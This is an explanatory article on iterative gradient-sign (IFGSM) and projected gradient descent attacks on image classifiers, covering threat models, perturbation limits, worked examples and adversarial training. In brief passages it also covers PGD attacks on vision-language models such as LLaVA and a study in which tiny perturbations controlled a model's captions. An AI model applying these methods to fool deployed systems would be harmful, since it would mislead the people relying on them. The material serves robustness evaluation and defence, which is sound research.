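# Iterative gradient-sign and projected gradient descent attacks on image classifiers: settings, stopping at a target confidence, and CleverHans

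## Image classifiers, adversarial images and what the attacker may do

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and picks one label from a fixed list. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier picks a wrong label. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) cites earlier work in which classifiers mislabelled adversarial images much more often than images with random noise, even when the noise was a much larger change. The attacker therefore needs to change the pixels in the right direction, which is usually computed from the classifier itself.

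The iterative fast gradient sign method (IFGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) do this in many small steps. They were first used to attack image classifiers in 2016 and 2017, and PGD is still a standard test of robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four classifiers' accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack beside their accuracy on untouched images. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) applies PGD to the image input of LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about pictures. People run these attacks mainly to measure a model's robustness or to make training images for a more robust one.

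### From pixels to confidences

The network receives a picture as a list of numbers, called "pixel values" here. A grey picture has one brightness value per pixel, and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for the photograph collection ImageNet, therefore has 150,528 pixel values. The attacks can adjust each one separately.

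The network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by weights fixed in training, adds the results up and applies a simple non-linear function. At the end stands one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

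Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, and $p_k$ is the classifier's confidence in that class. Suppose a picture gets logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the confidences are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier's label is the class with the highest confidence, which is always the class with the highest logit. The confidences depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would not change them.

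A confidence of 0.665 can be read as a 66.5% chance that the picture shows a cat only if the classifier is calibrated, which means, for example, that about 80 of every 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that a 110-layer network was on average much more confident than it was accurate. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that recent models such as ConvNeXt tend to be underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Calibration is a property of averages over a collection of images, so it gives no guarantee about a single image that an attacker has tuned to produce a high confidence.

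The attacks also need a measure of how badly the classifier is doing on a given class. They generally use the cross-entropy loss, which for one image $x$ and one class $y$ is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in that class:

$$J(x, y) = -\ln p_y$$

In the example, the loss is 0.41 for cat, 1.41 for dog and 2.41 for ship. The loss for a class is 0 when the classifier is fully confident in that class, and it grows without limit as the confidence approaches 0.

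### The gradient with respect to the pixels

Training changes a classifier's weights to lower the loss on the true class for a fixed set of images. An attack uses the same loss but changes the pixels and keeps the weights fixed. The attacker therefore wants the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x J$, which has one entry per pixel value. The sign of an entry indicates whether slightly increasing that value would raise or lower the loss, and its size indicates how fast the loss would change. These predictions are exact only for very small changes to the pixels.

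Backpropagation computes the whole list with one forward pass and one backward pass. Changing one pixel value at a time and rerunning the network to measure the change in the loss would take 150,528 extra runs for the ImageNet picture above. The forward pass computes the loss and stores every intermediate result. The backward pass works from the loss towards the input, computing the derivative of the loss with respect to each stored result. It starts with the logits. For softmax with cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to each logit is the confidence in that class, minus 1 if it is the class in the loss. With cat as the true class, the derivatives for cat, dog and ship are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090, so a higher cat logit lowers the loss and a higher dog or ship logit raises it. The backward pass then uses these values to compute the derivatives for each earlier layer and finally for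 the pixels.

One backward pass is enough because all inputs share the stored results. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of the technique, has a small worked example, the function $\ln(x_1) + x_1x_2 - \sin(x_2)$ at $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 5$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 5.5, the sum of 1/2 from the logarithm and 5 from the product. The same pass gives 1.716 for $x_2$, the sum of 2 from the product and −0.284 from the sine term. If the function had a hundred thousand inputs, that pass would give all their derivatives too. According to the survey, the full gradient takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as much, however many inputs there are. In its timing test with 50 inputs, the factor was 1.96, compared with 28.63 for numerical differentiation. The backward pass does require extra memory,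 because the stored results must be kept until it reaches them.

An attack of 100 steps repeats this 100 times per image. Testing 1,000 images that way takes 100,000 forward and backward passes.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A threat model is a set of assumptions, which security researchers write down in advance, about what an attacker knows, wants and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

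IFGSM and PGD in their ordinary form assume a white-box attacker, who has the model's architecture and all its weights and can therefore run the backward pass. A black-box attacker can at most send in images and see the outputs. Few real attackers hold the weights of the system they want to fool, but the white-box assumption is still reasonable because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out. Carlini and Wagner (2016) add in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that an attacker without the weights can train a substitute model by querying the original, attack the substitute, and use the resulting adversarial images on the original. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker, but the reverse does not hold.

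An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier picks any wrong label, so the attacker increases the loss on the true class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier picks one particular wrong label, the target class, so the attacker decreases the loss on that class. With the cat picture, an untargeted attack will probably produce "dog", whose logit is already close to that of "cat". An attacker who wants "ship" has to raise the lowest of the three logits above the other two.

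Targeted success is the stronger result, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. It can also be more informative. Kurakin and colleagues point out that untargeted attacks on ImageNet can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another, so they also aimed at the class the network considered least likely for each picture, which is a hard target. Carlini and Wagner distinguish targeted attacks by whether the target is a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class to reach, or the hardest. A targeted success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of these the experimenter used.

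### How far the pixels may move

The change to the image must be limited, because an attacker free to redraw it could paste in a ship. The limit is the perturbation size, written ε, and is measured using a distance between images, commonly the L∞ or L2 norm of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

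For example, an attacker might change the pixel values of a three-pixel greyscale image from (0.20, 0.50, 0.80) to (0.23, 0.46, 0.80). The changes are +0.03, −0.04 and 0.

- The L∞ distance is 0.04, the size of the largest change.
- The L2 distance is $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.04^2 + 0^2} = 0.05$.

If the attacker also changes the third pixel by 0.04, the L∞ distance stays at 0.04 while the L2 distance rises to 0.064. An L∞ limit restricts only the largest change to any pixel, so an attacker may as well change every pixel by the full amount. The set of images within ε of the original is called the ε-ball, although under L∞ it is a box.

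An ε is meaningful only for the norm it was chosen for. For example, changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by 0.016 gives an L∞ distance of 0.016 but an L2 distance of about 6.

Neither norm measures what people notice, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best. Carlini and colleagues call norm limits a highly restricted model of real threats, but defend them because the limits are precise enough to test against and a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

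The same ε can also be written on two scales. Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and Kurakin and colleagues state their perturbations on that scale. Most attack code uses fractions from 0 to 1, obtained by dividing by 255. A change of 8 on the first scale is therefore 8/255, about 0.031, on the second, and papers often write it as "ε = 8/255". The smallest change that an ordinary image file can hold is 1/255, about 0.004. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet network err with changes of that size, altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

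Mixing up the scales ruins an experiment without producing an error message. An ε of 8 on a 0-to-1 image is no limit, and an ε of 0.031 on a 0-to-255 image allows a change of less than one grey level. Many networks add a third scale by subtracting an average from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation before the first layer. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, avoids the problem by skipping that step and attacking the raw values between 0 and 1.

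### Scoring an attack

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attacker achieved his goal, and experimenters often count only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. Durgule, for example, tracks the attack only on such images. Reznik and colleagues' figures for four classifiers, tested on 1,000 ImageNet images with an L∞ limit of 4/255, show how much the two scores can differ. The last column is calculated from the first two, assuming that an image mislabelled before the attack stays mislabelled.

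| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | PGD success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% | 34.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 30.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% | 21.7% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% | 19.8% |

ResNet-101 classified 710 of the 1,000 pictures correctly before the attack and 465 after PGD. The attack therefore succeeded on 245 of 710 pictures, or 34.5%. Subtracting robust accuracy from 100% would give 53.5%, but that figure includes the 290 pictures that the classifier got wrong before the attack. The gap between the two figures is larger for targeted attacks, because a picture classified as neither its true class nor the target lowers robust accuracy but doesn't count as a success.

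ResNet-101 classified only 422 pictures correctly under AutoAttack, a fixed set of several different attacks. So PGD missed an adversarial version within the ε-ball for at least 43 pictures. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack on the same pictures at the same ε can lower it.

High robust accuracy also does not guarantee that a classifier judges images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated pictures on which pairs of these robust classifiers disagreed strongly, and had 60 people choose between the two labels. On the pictures made to set a given classifier against another, that classifier predicted people's choices at about chance level (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority view of other participants predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, since the pictures were built to expose disagreement, but it is still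 good evidence that stability inside a small ε-ball and human-like judgement are separate properties.

### Measuring and training

Testing robustness with an attacker can reveal rare failures that random disturbances would probably miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for one.

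The second use is adversarial training, in which the trainer attacks the model while it is still learning and has it learn from the results. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put both uses into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the allowed change δ to the image (from the set $S$, here the ε-ball) that gives the highest loss $L$. The outer part is the training, which chooses the weights θ to make this worst loss small on average. Mądry and colleagues used PGD as the inner attack to train a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. The network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

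Researchers differ in how they mix adversarial images into training. Durgule gave the clean and adversarial versions equal weight in the loss and ran 20 PGD steps for each adversarial image. The four classifiers in the table were trained with three-step PGD, a far weaker attack than the 100-step one used to test them. The obvious reason for using so few steps is to save computation, since adversarial training has to keep generating new attacks as the network's weights change.

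## How the one-step, iterated and projected attacks work

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) by treating the loss as a linear function of the pixels. FGSM changes the image in one step and needs only one gradient. Iterative FGSM (IFGSM) repeats this with smaller steps, and projected gradient descent (PGD) usually also starts from a random point.

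### One step: FGSM

Write $g$ for the gradient $\nabla_x J(x, y)$ of the loss on the true class, and δ for the change to the image. Close to the original image, the loss is approximately

$$J(x+\delta, y) \approx J(x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while no $\delta_i$ exceeds ε in size. Each pixel value appears in only one term, and the L∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $\delta_i = +\epsilon$. If it is negative, the best choice is $-\epsilon$. Either way the term contributes $\epsilon|g_i|$, and the whole solution is

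$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so even a pixel value with very little influence moves by the full ε. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) prints the formula without the sign function. Coding it that way produces a different attack, in which pixels move in proportion to their gradients and ε no longer limits the change.

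The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of all the $|g_i|$, so it grows with the number of pixels. If an ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values, every gradient entry is +0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 0.007, then moving every pixel in the direction that increases the loss raises the linearised loss by about 10.5. Moving every pixel by 0.007 in a random direction changes it by only about 0.027, because the contributions mostly cancel. This is why an attack succeeds where much larger random noise fails. It also suggests that training on noisy images should give little protection, which Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their ordinary network mislabelled 89.4% of FGSM images. Networks trained with random noise of the same size mislabelled 86.2% and 90.4%, while one trained on FGSM images mislabelled 17.9%.

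For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the exact worst-case change for a given ε. The score for the true class is linear in the pixels, so the FGSM step lowers it as much as possible, and the loss always rises as that score falls. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell the digits 3 and 7 apart. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25.

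A deep network is only roughly linear, and only near the original image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, report an FGSM error rate on ImageNet of about 63% to 69% for ε from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. The error rate changed little over this sixteenfold increase in perturbation size, as one would expect if the gradient at the original image is a poor guide further away.

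### Many small steps: IFGSM

The obvious remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again, and continue from there. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this attack in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_n, y))\big\}$$

In words:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image $x_n$.
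3. Move every pixel value by the step size α along the sign of its gradient entry.
4. Clip the result, so that it stays inside the ε-ball and remains a valid image.
5. Repeat from line 2 until N steps are done.

The clipping in line 4 works on one pixel value at a time. If $x_i$ is the original value and $x'_i$ the value after the step, then on the 0-to-255 scale

$$\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}(x')_i = \min\{255,\; x_i+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i-\epsilon,\; x'_i\}\}$$

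The inner maximum raises values that are too low, and the outer minimum lowers values that are too high. With ε = 8, a pixel value of 100 must stay between 92 and 108, and a value of 250 must stay between 242 and 255.

The limits depend on the original image $x$ and stay the same throughout the run. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-loss attack and regularized attack*, derives the iteration by applying the FGSM argument to each new image, but his formula limits only the individual step and the valid pixel range. Ten steps of 0.02 under that formula could move a pixel by 0.2, even if the intended ε is smaller.

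### Aiming at a chosen class

To reach a target class $y_t$, the attacker lowers the loss on that class, so the class in the formula changes and the plus sign becomes a minus:

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_n - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_n, y_t))\big\}$$

Since the loss is minus the logarithm of the target class's confidence, each small step that lowers the loss raises that confidence. The attacker needs to both put the target class into the loss and change the plus sign to a minus, because keeping the plus sign would drive the image away from the target. The same two changes turn FGSM into a one-step targeted attack.

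In the least-likely-class method, the target is the class that gets the lowest confidence on the original image:

$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_k\, p_k(x)$$

For the cat picture described earlier, the target is "ship". The attacker picks the target before the first step and keeps it for the whole run. Picking it doesn't require the true label, and with a well-trained classifier the target usually looks nothing like the picture.

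MathWorks' *Generate Untargeted and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Image Classification* compares a one-step attack with an iterated one on a photograph of a golden retriever. Untargeted FGSM changes the label to "Saluki", another breed of dog. Thirty targeted steps, with a step size of 1 and an ε of 5 on the 0-to-255 scale, change the same network's label to "great white shark".

### A worked example with two pixels

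An image with two pixels is enough to show how one large step can lose to several small ones. Both pixels start at 0.5, the perturbation size ε is 0.1, and the step size α is 0.02. The classifier has two classes, the true class and the target class. Write $a$ and $b$ for the changes to the two pixels, and let the target logit minus the true logit be

$$m = -3 + 40a + 40b - 400b^2$$

With two classes, softmax gives a target confidence of $1/(1+e^{-m})$, which is 0.047 for the original image. Raising $m$ always lowers the loss on the target class, so each attack step follows the signs of the slopes of $m$. The slope in $a$ is 40 everywhere. The slope in $b$ is $40 - 800b$, which is zero at $b = 0.05$ and negative above it.

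| Image | $a$ | $b$ | Slope in $b$ here | $m$ | Target confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 40 | −3.00 | 0.047 |
| FGSM, one step of 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −40 | 1.00 | 0.731 |
| IFGSM, step 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 24 | −1.56 | 0.174 |
| IFGSM, step 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 8 | −0.44 | 0.392 |
| IFGSM, step 3 | 0.06 | 0.06 | −8 | 0.36 | 0.589 |
| IFGSM, step 4 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 8 | 1.16 | 0.761 |
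| IFGSM, step 5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −8 | 1.96 | 0.877 |

FGSM computes its gradient at the original image, where both slopes are 40, and moves both pixels up by 0.1. This is the best possible move for $a$, but twice as far as it should be for $b$. At $b = 0.1$ the terms $40b$ and $-400b^2$ are +4 and −4, so changing the second pixel leaves $m$ unchanged. The linear approximation predicts $m = 5$, but the true value is 1.

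IFGSM moves the same way for three steps, since the slope in $b$ is still positive at 0.02 and 0.04. At 0.06 the recomputed slope is negative, so the fourth step takes $b$ back to 0.04 while $a$ keeps rising. The target confidence passes the FGSM result at step 4 and reaches 0.877 at step 5. The highest value in the ε-ball is 0.881, at $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.05$. IFGSM falls slightly short of it because $b$ keeps jumping between 0.04 and 0.06. Smaller steps would reduce these jumps. The label changes at step 3, when the target confidence passes 0.5, so an attacker who only needs a confidence above 0.5 could stop there.

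IFGSM's gain over FGSM comes entirely from the curved term $-400b^2$. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. The first IFGSM step is a fifth as long as the FGSM step, so the linear prediction for $m$ is off by 0.16 instead of 4. Without the curved term, the model would be linear and both slopes would stay at 40. IFGSM would then move in a straight line to (0.1, 0.1), the same corner FGSM reaches in one step. Both attacks would end at $m = 5$ and a target confidence of 0.993, but IFGSM would need five gradients instead of one.

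### How much iteration gains on ImageNet

Results from Kurakin and colleagues' second paper allow a comparison on an Inception v3 classifier with ordinary training and about 78% accuracy on untouched ImageNet pictures. The figures are accuracy after the attack, so lower means a stronger attack. Values of ε are on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
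| One step, least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| IFGSM, untargeted | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| IFGSM, least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The one-step attack doesn't get stronger as ε increases beyond 4, and it is slightly weaker at 16 than at 8, much as pixel $b$ overshoots in the example. Iterating makes the attack much stronger when it steps towards the least likely class, but barely helps when it steps away from the true class, contrary to what the two-pixel example suggests. The experiment therefore doesn't support a general rule that more steps always give a much stronger attack, since the loss and the target also matter.

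The same paper reports a misclassification rate above 99% for the iterated least-likely-class attack, but in the table that holds only at ε = 16. The rate counts any wrong label, not just the target class, so the targeted success rate may be lower.

Results conflict on whether one-step or iterated attacks transfer better, meaning that images made on one model also fool another. Kurakin and colleagues found that iterated attacks transferred somewhat less well on ImageNet, and they recommended one-step attacks for transfer. Mądry and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10 with two ordinarily trained copies of the same small network. FGSM images made on one copy left the other with 32.9% accuracy, and seven-step PGD images left it with 6.6%. Transfer is easy between two copies of one architecture, so neither result is conclusive.

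### PGD: random starts, projection and the L2 step

Mądry and colleagues write the iteration with a general projection Π in place of the clipping:

$$x_{n+1} = \Pi\big(x_n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_n, y))\big)$$

Projection moves an image that has left the ε-ball to the nearest point inside it. Under L∞ the ball is a box, and the nearest point is the one that clipping gives. So for L∞ the formula describes the same step as IFGSM. (In their paper, the gradient carries no step index. Read literally, every step would use the gradient at the original image, and the attack would end up where FGSM does.)

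PGD differs from IFGSM in that it usually starts at a random point in the ε-ball, which the attacker gets by adding to each pixel value an independent random amount between −ε and +ε. IFGSM always starts from the original image and follows the same path. If that path ends at a weak adversarial example, rerunning IFGSM doesn't help, whereas rerunning PGD from a new random start gives a new path.

To explore how the loss varies inside the ε-ball, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball would be, yet for any one image their losses were very similar, with no outliers. This suggests that an image has many different adversarial versions of roughly equal strength and that a single run usually finds a fairly good one.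 Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack using only gradients of the loss will do much better than PGD, though they grant that even 100,000 runs could miss a rare, much higher peak. AutoAttack beat PGD in Reznik and colleagues' test, but that doesn't refute the conjecture, because AutoAttack is a mixed set of attacks.

With an L2 limit, the pixels share one budget, and moving one pixel further leaves less for the others. The argument that gave the sign step no longer applies. For a change of fixed straight-line length, the sum $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$ is largest when the change points along the gradient itself, so the step becomes

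$$x_{n+1} = \Pi\left(x_n + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\right)$$

where $g$ is now the gradient at $x_n$. Projection measures the L2 length of the total change and, if it exceeds ε, multiplies the whole change by ε divided by that length. The pixels must then still be clipped to the valid range. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, lists the one-step version under the name "Fast Gradient L2".

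In the two-pixel example, the slopes after the second IFGSM step are 40 for $a$ and 8 for $b$. A sign step moves both pixels by 0.02, which takes $b$ past its best value. An L2 step of length 0.02 from the same point would move $a$ by 0.0196 and $b$ by only 0.0039.

Dividing the gradient by its length also prevents the steps from becoming too small. When a classifier is almost certain of the true class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is usually tiny, so an attack that multiplied the raw gradient by α would hardly change the image. Sign steps avoid this problem because they ignore the gradient's size. Mądry and colleagues say they chose sign steps because the step size is then simpler to set. A commenter on GitHub reports that the group's own attack code also normalises the gradient before scaling it.

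### One iteration, four names

IFGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM), FGSM^k (where k is the number of steps) and PGD without a random start are all the same L∞ iteration. *Gradient-based attacks*, in the documentation for the attack library Foolbox, lists BIM and gives FGSM^k and PGD without a random start as alternative names. CleverHans, another attack library, uses one class for both BIM and Mądry and colleagues' attack, and the random-start setting determines which one runs. MathWorks uses "BIM" and "projected gradient descent" for the iterated attack without mentioning the starting point. A reader who finds "PGD" in a paper therefore has to check whether the runs began at random points.

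The name PGD is also inaccurate. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, objects that an untargeted attack increases the loss, so the method is ascent. Mądry and colleagues avoid this problem by calling it descent on the negative loss. Cevher also distinguishes the textbook method, which follows the gradient itself, from the repeated FGSM steps that practitioners prefer.

### When projection cancels a step

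A small enough step along the sign of the gradient always improves the loss unless the gradient is zero, but projection can remove that improvement. Under L∞, clipping can shorten a pixel's move, possibly to nothing, but never makes the pixel move against its gradient. If clipping restricts the pixels that would have helped most, the curvature of the loss can outweigh the small improvement from the remaining movement.

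IFGSM reaches that point in the two-pixel example at step 6. The first pixel is already at its limit, so clipping cancels its move to 0.12. The second pixel goes from 0.06 back to 0.04, where $m$ has exactly the same value, and the target confidence stays at 0.877 in this and every later step.

A clipped step can also lower the target confidence. Suppose PGD starts at the random point $a = 0.03$, $b = -0.035$, where the target confidence is 0.024. The next four steps raise it to 0.156, 0.498, 0.794 and 0.880, and the image is then at $a = 0.10$, $b = 0.045$. The slope in $b$ is still slightly positive, so the fifth step moves $b$ to 0.065, while clipping holds $a$ in place. This moves $b$ too far, and the target confidence drops to 0.871. Without the limit, $a$ would have moved to 0.12, which would have raised the confidence by more than the change in $b$ lowered it. An attacker can avoid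 this drop by keeping the best image found so far instead of the last one.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, measured how often projected steps fail in a more complicated attack. In test-time adaptation, a deployed classifier keeps adjusting to the unlabelled images it receives. The attacker submits altered images so that the classifier assigns the target class to other people's images that carry a certain trigger pattern. Nguyen and Nguyen tested the attack on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar damage, using an L∞ limit of 16/255 and 500 steps. In one experiment, they discarded every projected step that did not lower the attack loss.

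Between 3.18% and 3.41% of the steps failed this test, or about 16 or 17 steps in a run of 500, depending on which of five adaptation methods the classifier used. Discarding these steps lowered the success rate by 0.18 to 0.38 percentage points, for example from 89.59% to 89.28% with one of the methods.

The figure of about 3% doesn't apply to IFGSM or PGD. Nguyen and Nguyen's steps don't use the sign of the gradient, and their direction is a compromise between attack success and avoiding detection. The figure also includes every step that failed to lower the loss, even those that would have failed without projection. For an ordinary attack, the share of failed steps also depends on how long the run continues after it stops improving. In the two-pixel example, none of the first five IFGSM steps fail, but all later ones do.

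### PGD inside adversarial training

In the min-max formula for adversarial training, the inner problem is the attack. FGSM solves the inner problem for a linear approximation of the network. PGD works on the network itself and finds a good solution, but with no guarantee that it is the best.

The trainer then has to update the weights. This changes the worst image too, so lowering the loss on the old worst image might not lower the new worst loss. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth losses, if the attack has found the true maximum, moving the weights against the gradient of the loss at that image lowers the worst loss. The trainer can therefore treat the adversarial image as fixed if the update is small enough.

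Neither condition holds exactly in practice, because common network layers have kinks where the derivative jumps, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues rely on the observation that the worst-case loss still fell during training. Their CIFAR-10 results show how much the quality of the inner attack matters. The figures are for one small network architecture, with an ε of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

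| Training images | Accuracy, no attack | FGSM | FGSM after a small random change | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |

The network trained on FGSM images looks almost immune to FGSM but has no resistance to PGD. It even classifies FGSM images better than unmodified ones. Kurakin and colleagues saw the same effect on ImageNet and called it label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its change, and the change is simple and predictable enough that the network can learn to infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they used iterated attacks or attacks that did not need the true label. They therefore advise against measuring robustness with FGSM computed from the true label.

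A random start does not always make an attack stronger. In the table, a small random change before the FGSM step strengthens the attack on the ordinary network but weakens it on the PGD-trained one. A one-step attack has no later steps in which to correct a bad starting point.

Training on PGD images protects classifiers against PGD but lowers their accuracy on unmodified images by 13 percentage points. Kurakin and colleagues found no benefit from training with iterated attacks on ImageNet and suggested that much larger models might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues' experiments partly support that suggestion. Their smallest networks, when trained against PGD, learned to give every image the same label, while larger ones reached a lower worst-case loss. PGD training later worked on ImageNet, as the classifiers in Reznik and colleagues' test show.

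## Choosing the size of the perturbation

An attack tests whether the classifier keeps its label on every image within the perturbation size ε of the original. Changing ε changes what is tested, while the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts only affect how well the attack tests it.

This is easy to see in the two-pixel image, where the exact answers are simple to calculate. The attacker should raise the first pixel by the full ε and the second by ε or 0.05, whichever is smaller.

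| ε | Best $a$ | Best $b$ | $m$ | Highest possible target confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −1.56 | 0.174 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.44 | 0.392 |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.599 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.881 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 6.00 | 0.998 |

The label can change only if ε is above 0.05, so the classifier is robust on this image at 0.04 but not at 0.06. At ε = 0.10, the highest possible target confidence is 0.881. IFGSM came close, reaching 0.877, while FGSM fell well short at 0.731.

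The same distinction holds for real classifiers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), the guide to a public benchmark of robust classifiers, attacks one CIFAR-10 model on 50 test pictures at ε = 8/255. A simple PGD attack leaves 58% correctly classified, and two of AutoAttack's four component attacks leave 52%. The lower figure is the better estimate of robustness at 8/255. An attack at 16/255 would probably lower the figure further, but it wouldn't improve that estimate.

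True robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, because the larger ε-ball contains the smaller one. If measured accuracy rises, as it did for the one-step attack on ImageNet between ε = 8 and ε = 16, that is a sign that the attack is failing to find some adversarial images.

Some experiments don't separate the size of the perturbation from the thoroughness of the search. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (Xu, Wang et al., 2025) grades its attacks on visual question-answering models into five levels of severity, using parameters such as iteration count and step size. If accuracy falls from one level to the next, the cause could be a larger permitted change or just a more thorough search.

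### The usual values

Most experiments use one of a few L∞ limits. The last column gives the L2 length of the change when every pixel value moves by the full limit.

| Data set | Pixel values per image | L∞ limit (0-to-1 scale) | L2 length of the largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 16/255 | 24.3 |

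Mądry and colleagues used the MNIST and CIFAR-10 values for both training and testing. For ImageNet, 16/255 is the upper end of the range that Kurakin and colleagues settled on, and 4/255 is the limit in Croce and colleagues' evaluation. These values are conventions, and 8/255 has no special significance for human vision. The main reason to keep to them is that results at the same ε are comparable.

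The MNIST limit is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 limit, yet Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest PGD attack, while their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8%. This is probably because most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, whereas colour photographs have many values in between. A change of 0.3 takes a black pixel to 0.3 and a white one to 0.7, so a network can still tell them apart with a threshold at 0.5.

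Researchers have not settled on a perturbation limit for attacks on models that answer questions about pictures. Fox and colleagues review attacks with L∞ limits from 1/255 to 64/255, and in one of those studies, 1/255 was enough to control OpenFlamingo's captions. In their own test, Llama 3.2 Vision lost less accuracy than LLaVA, particularly at larger perturbation sizes. An experimenter who tests only one small ε could miss such a difference, so it is better to report accuracy at several values.

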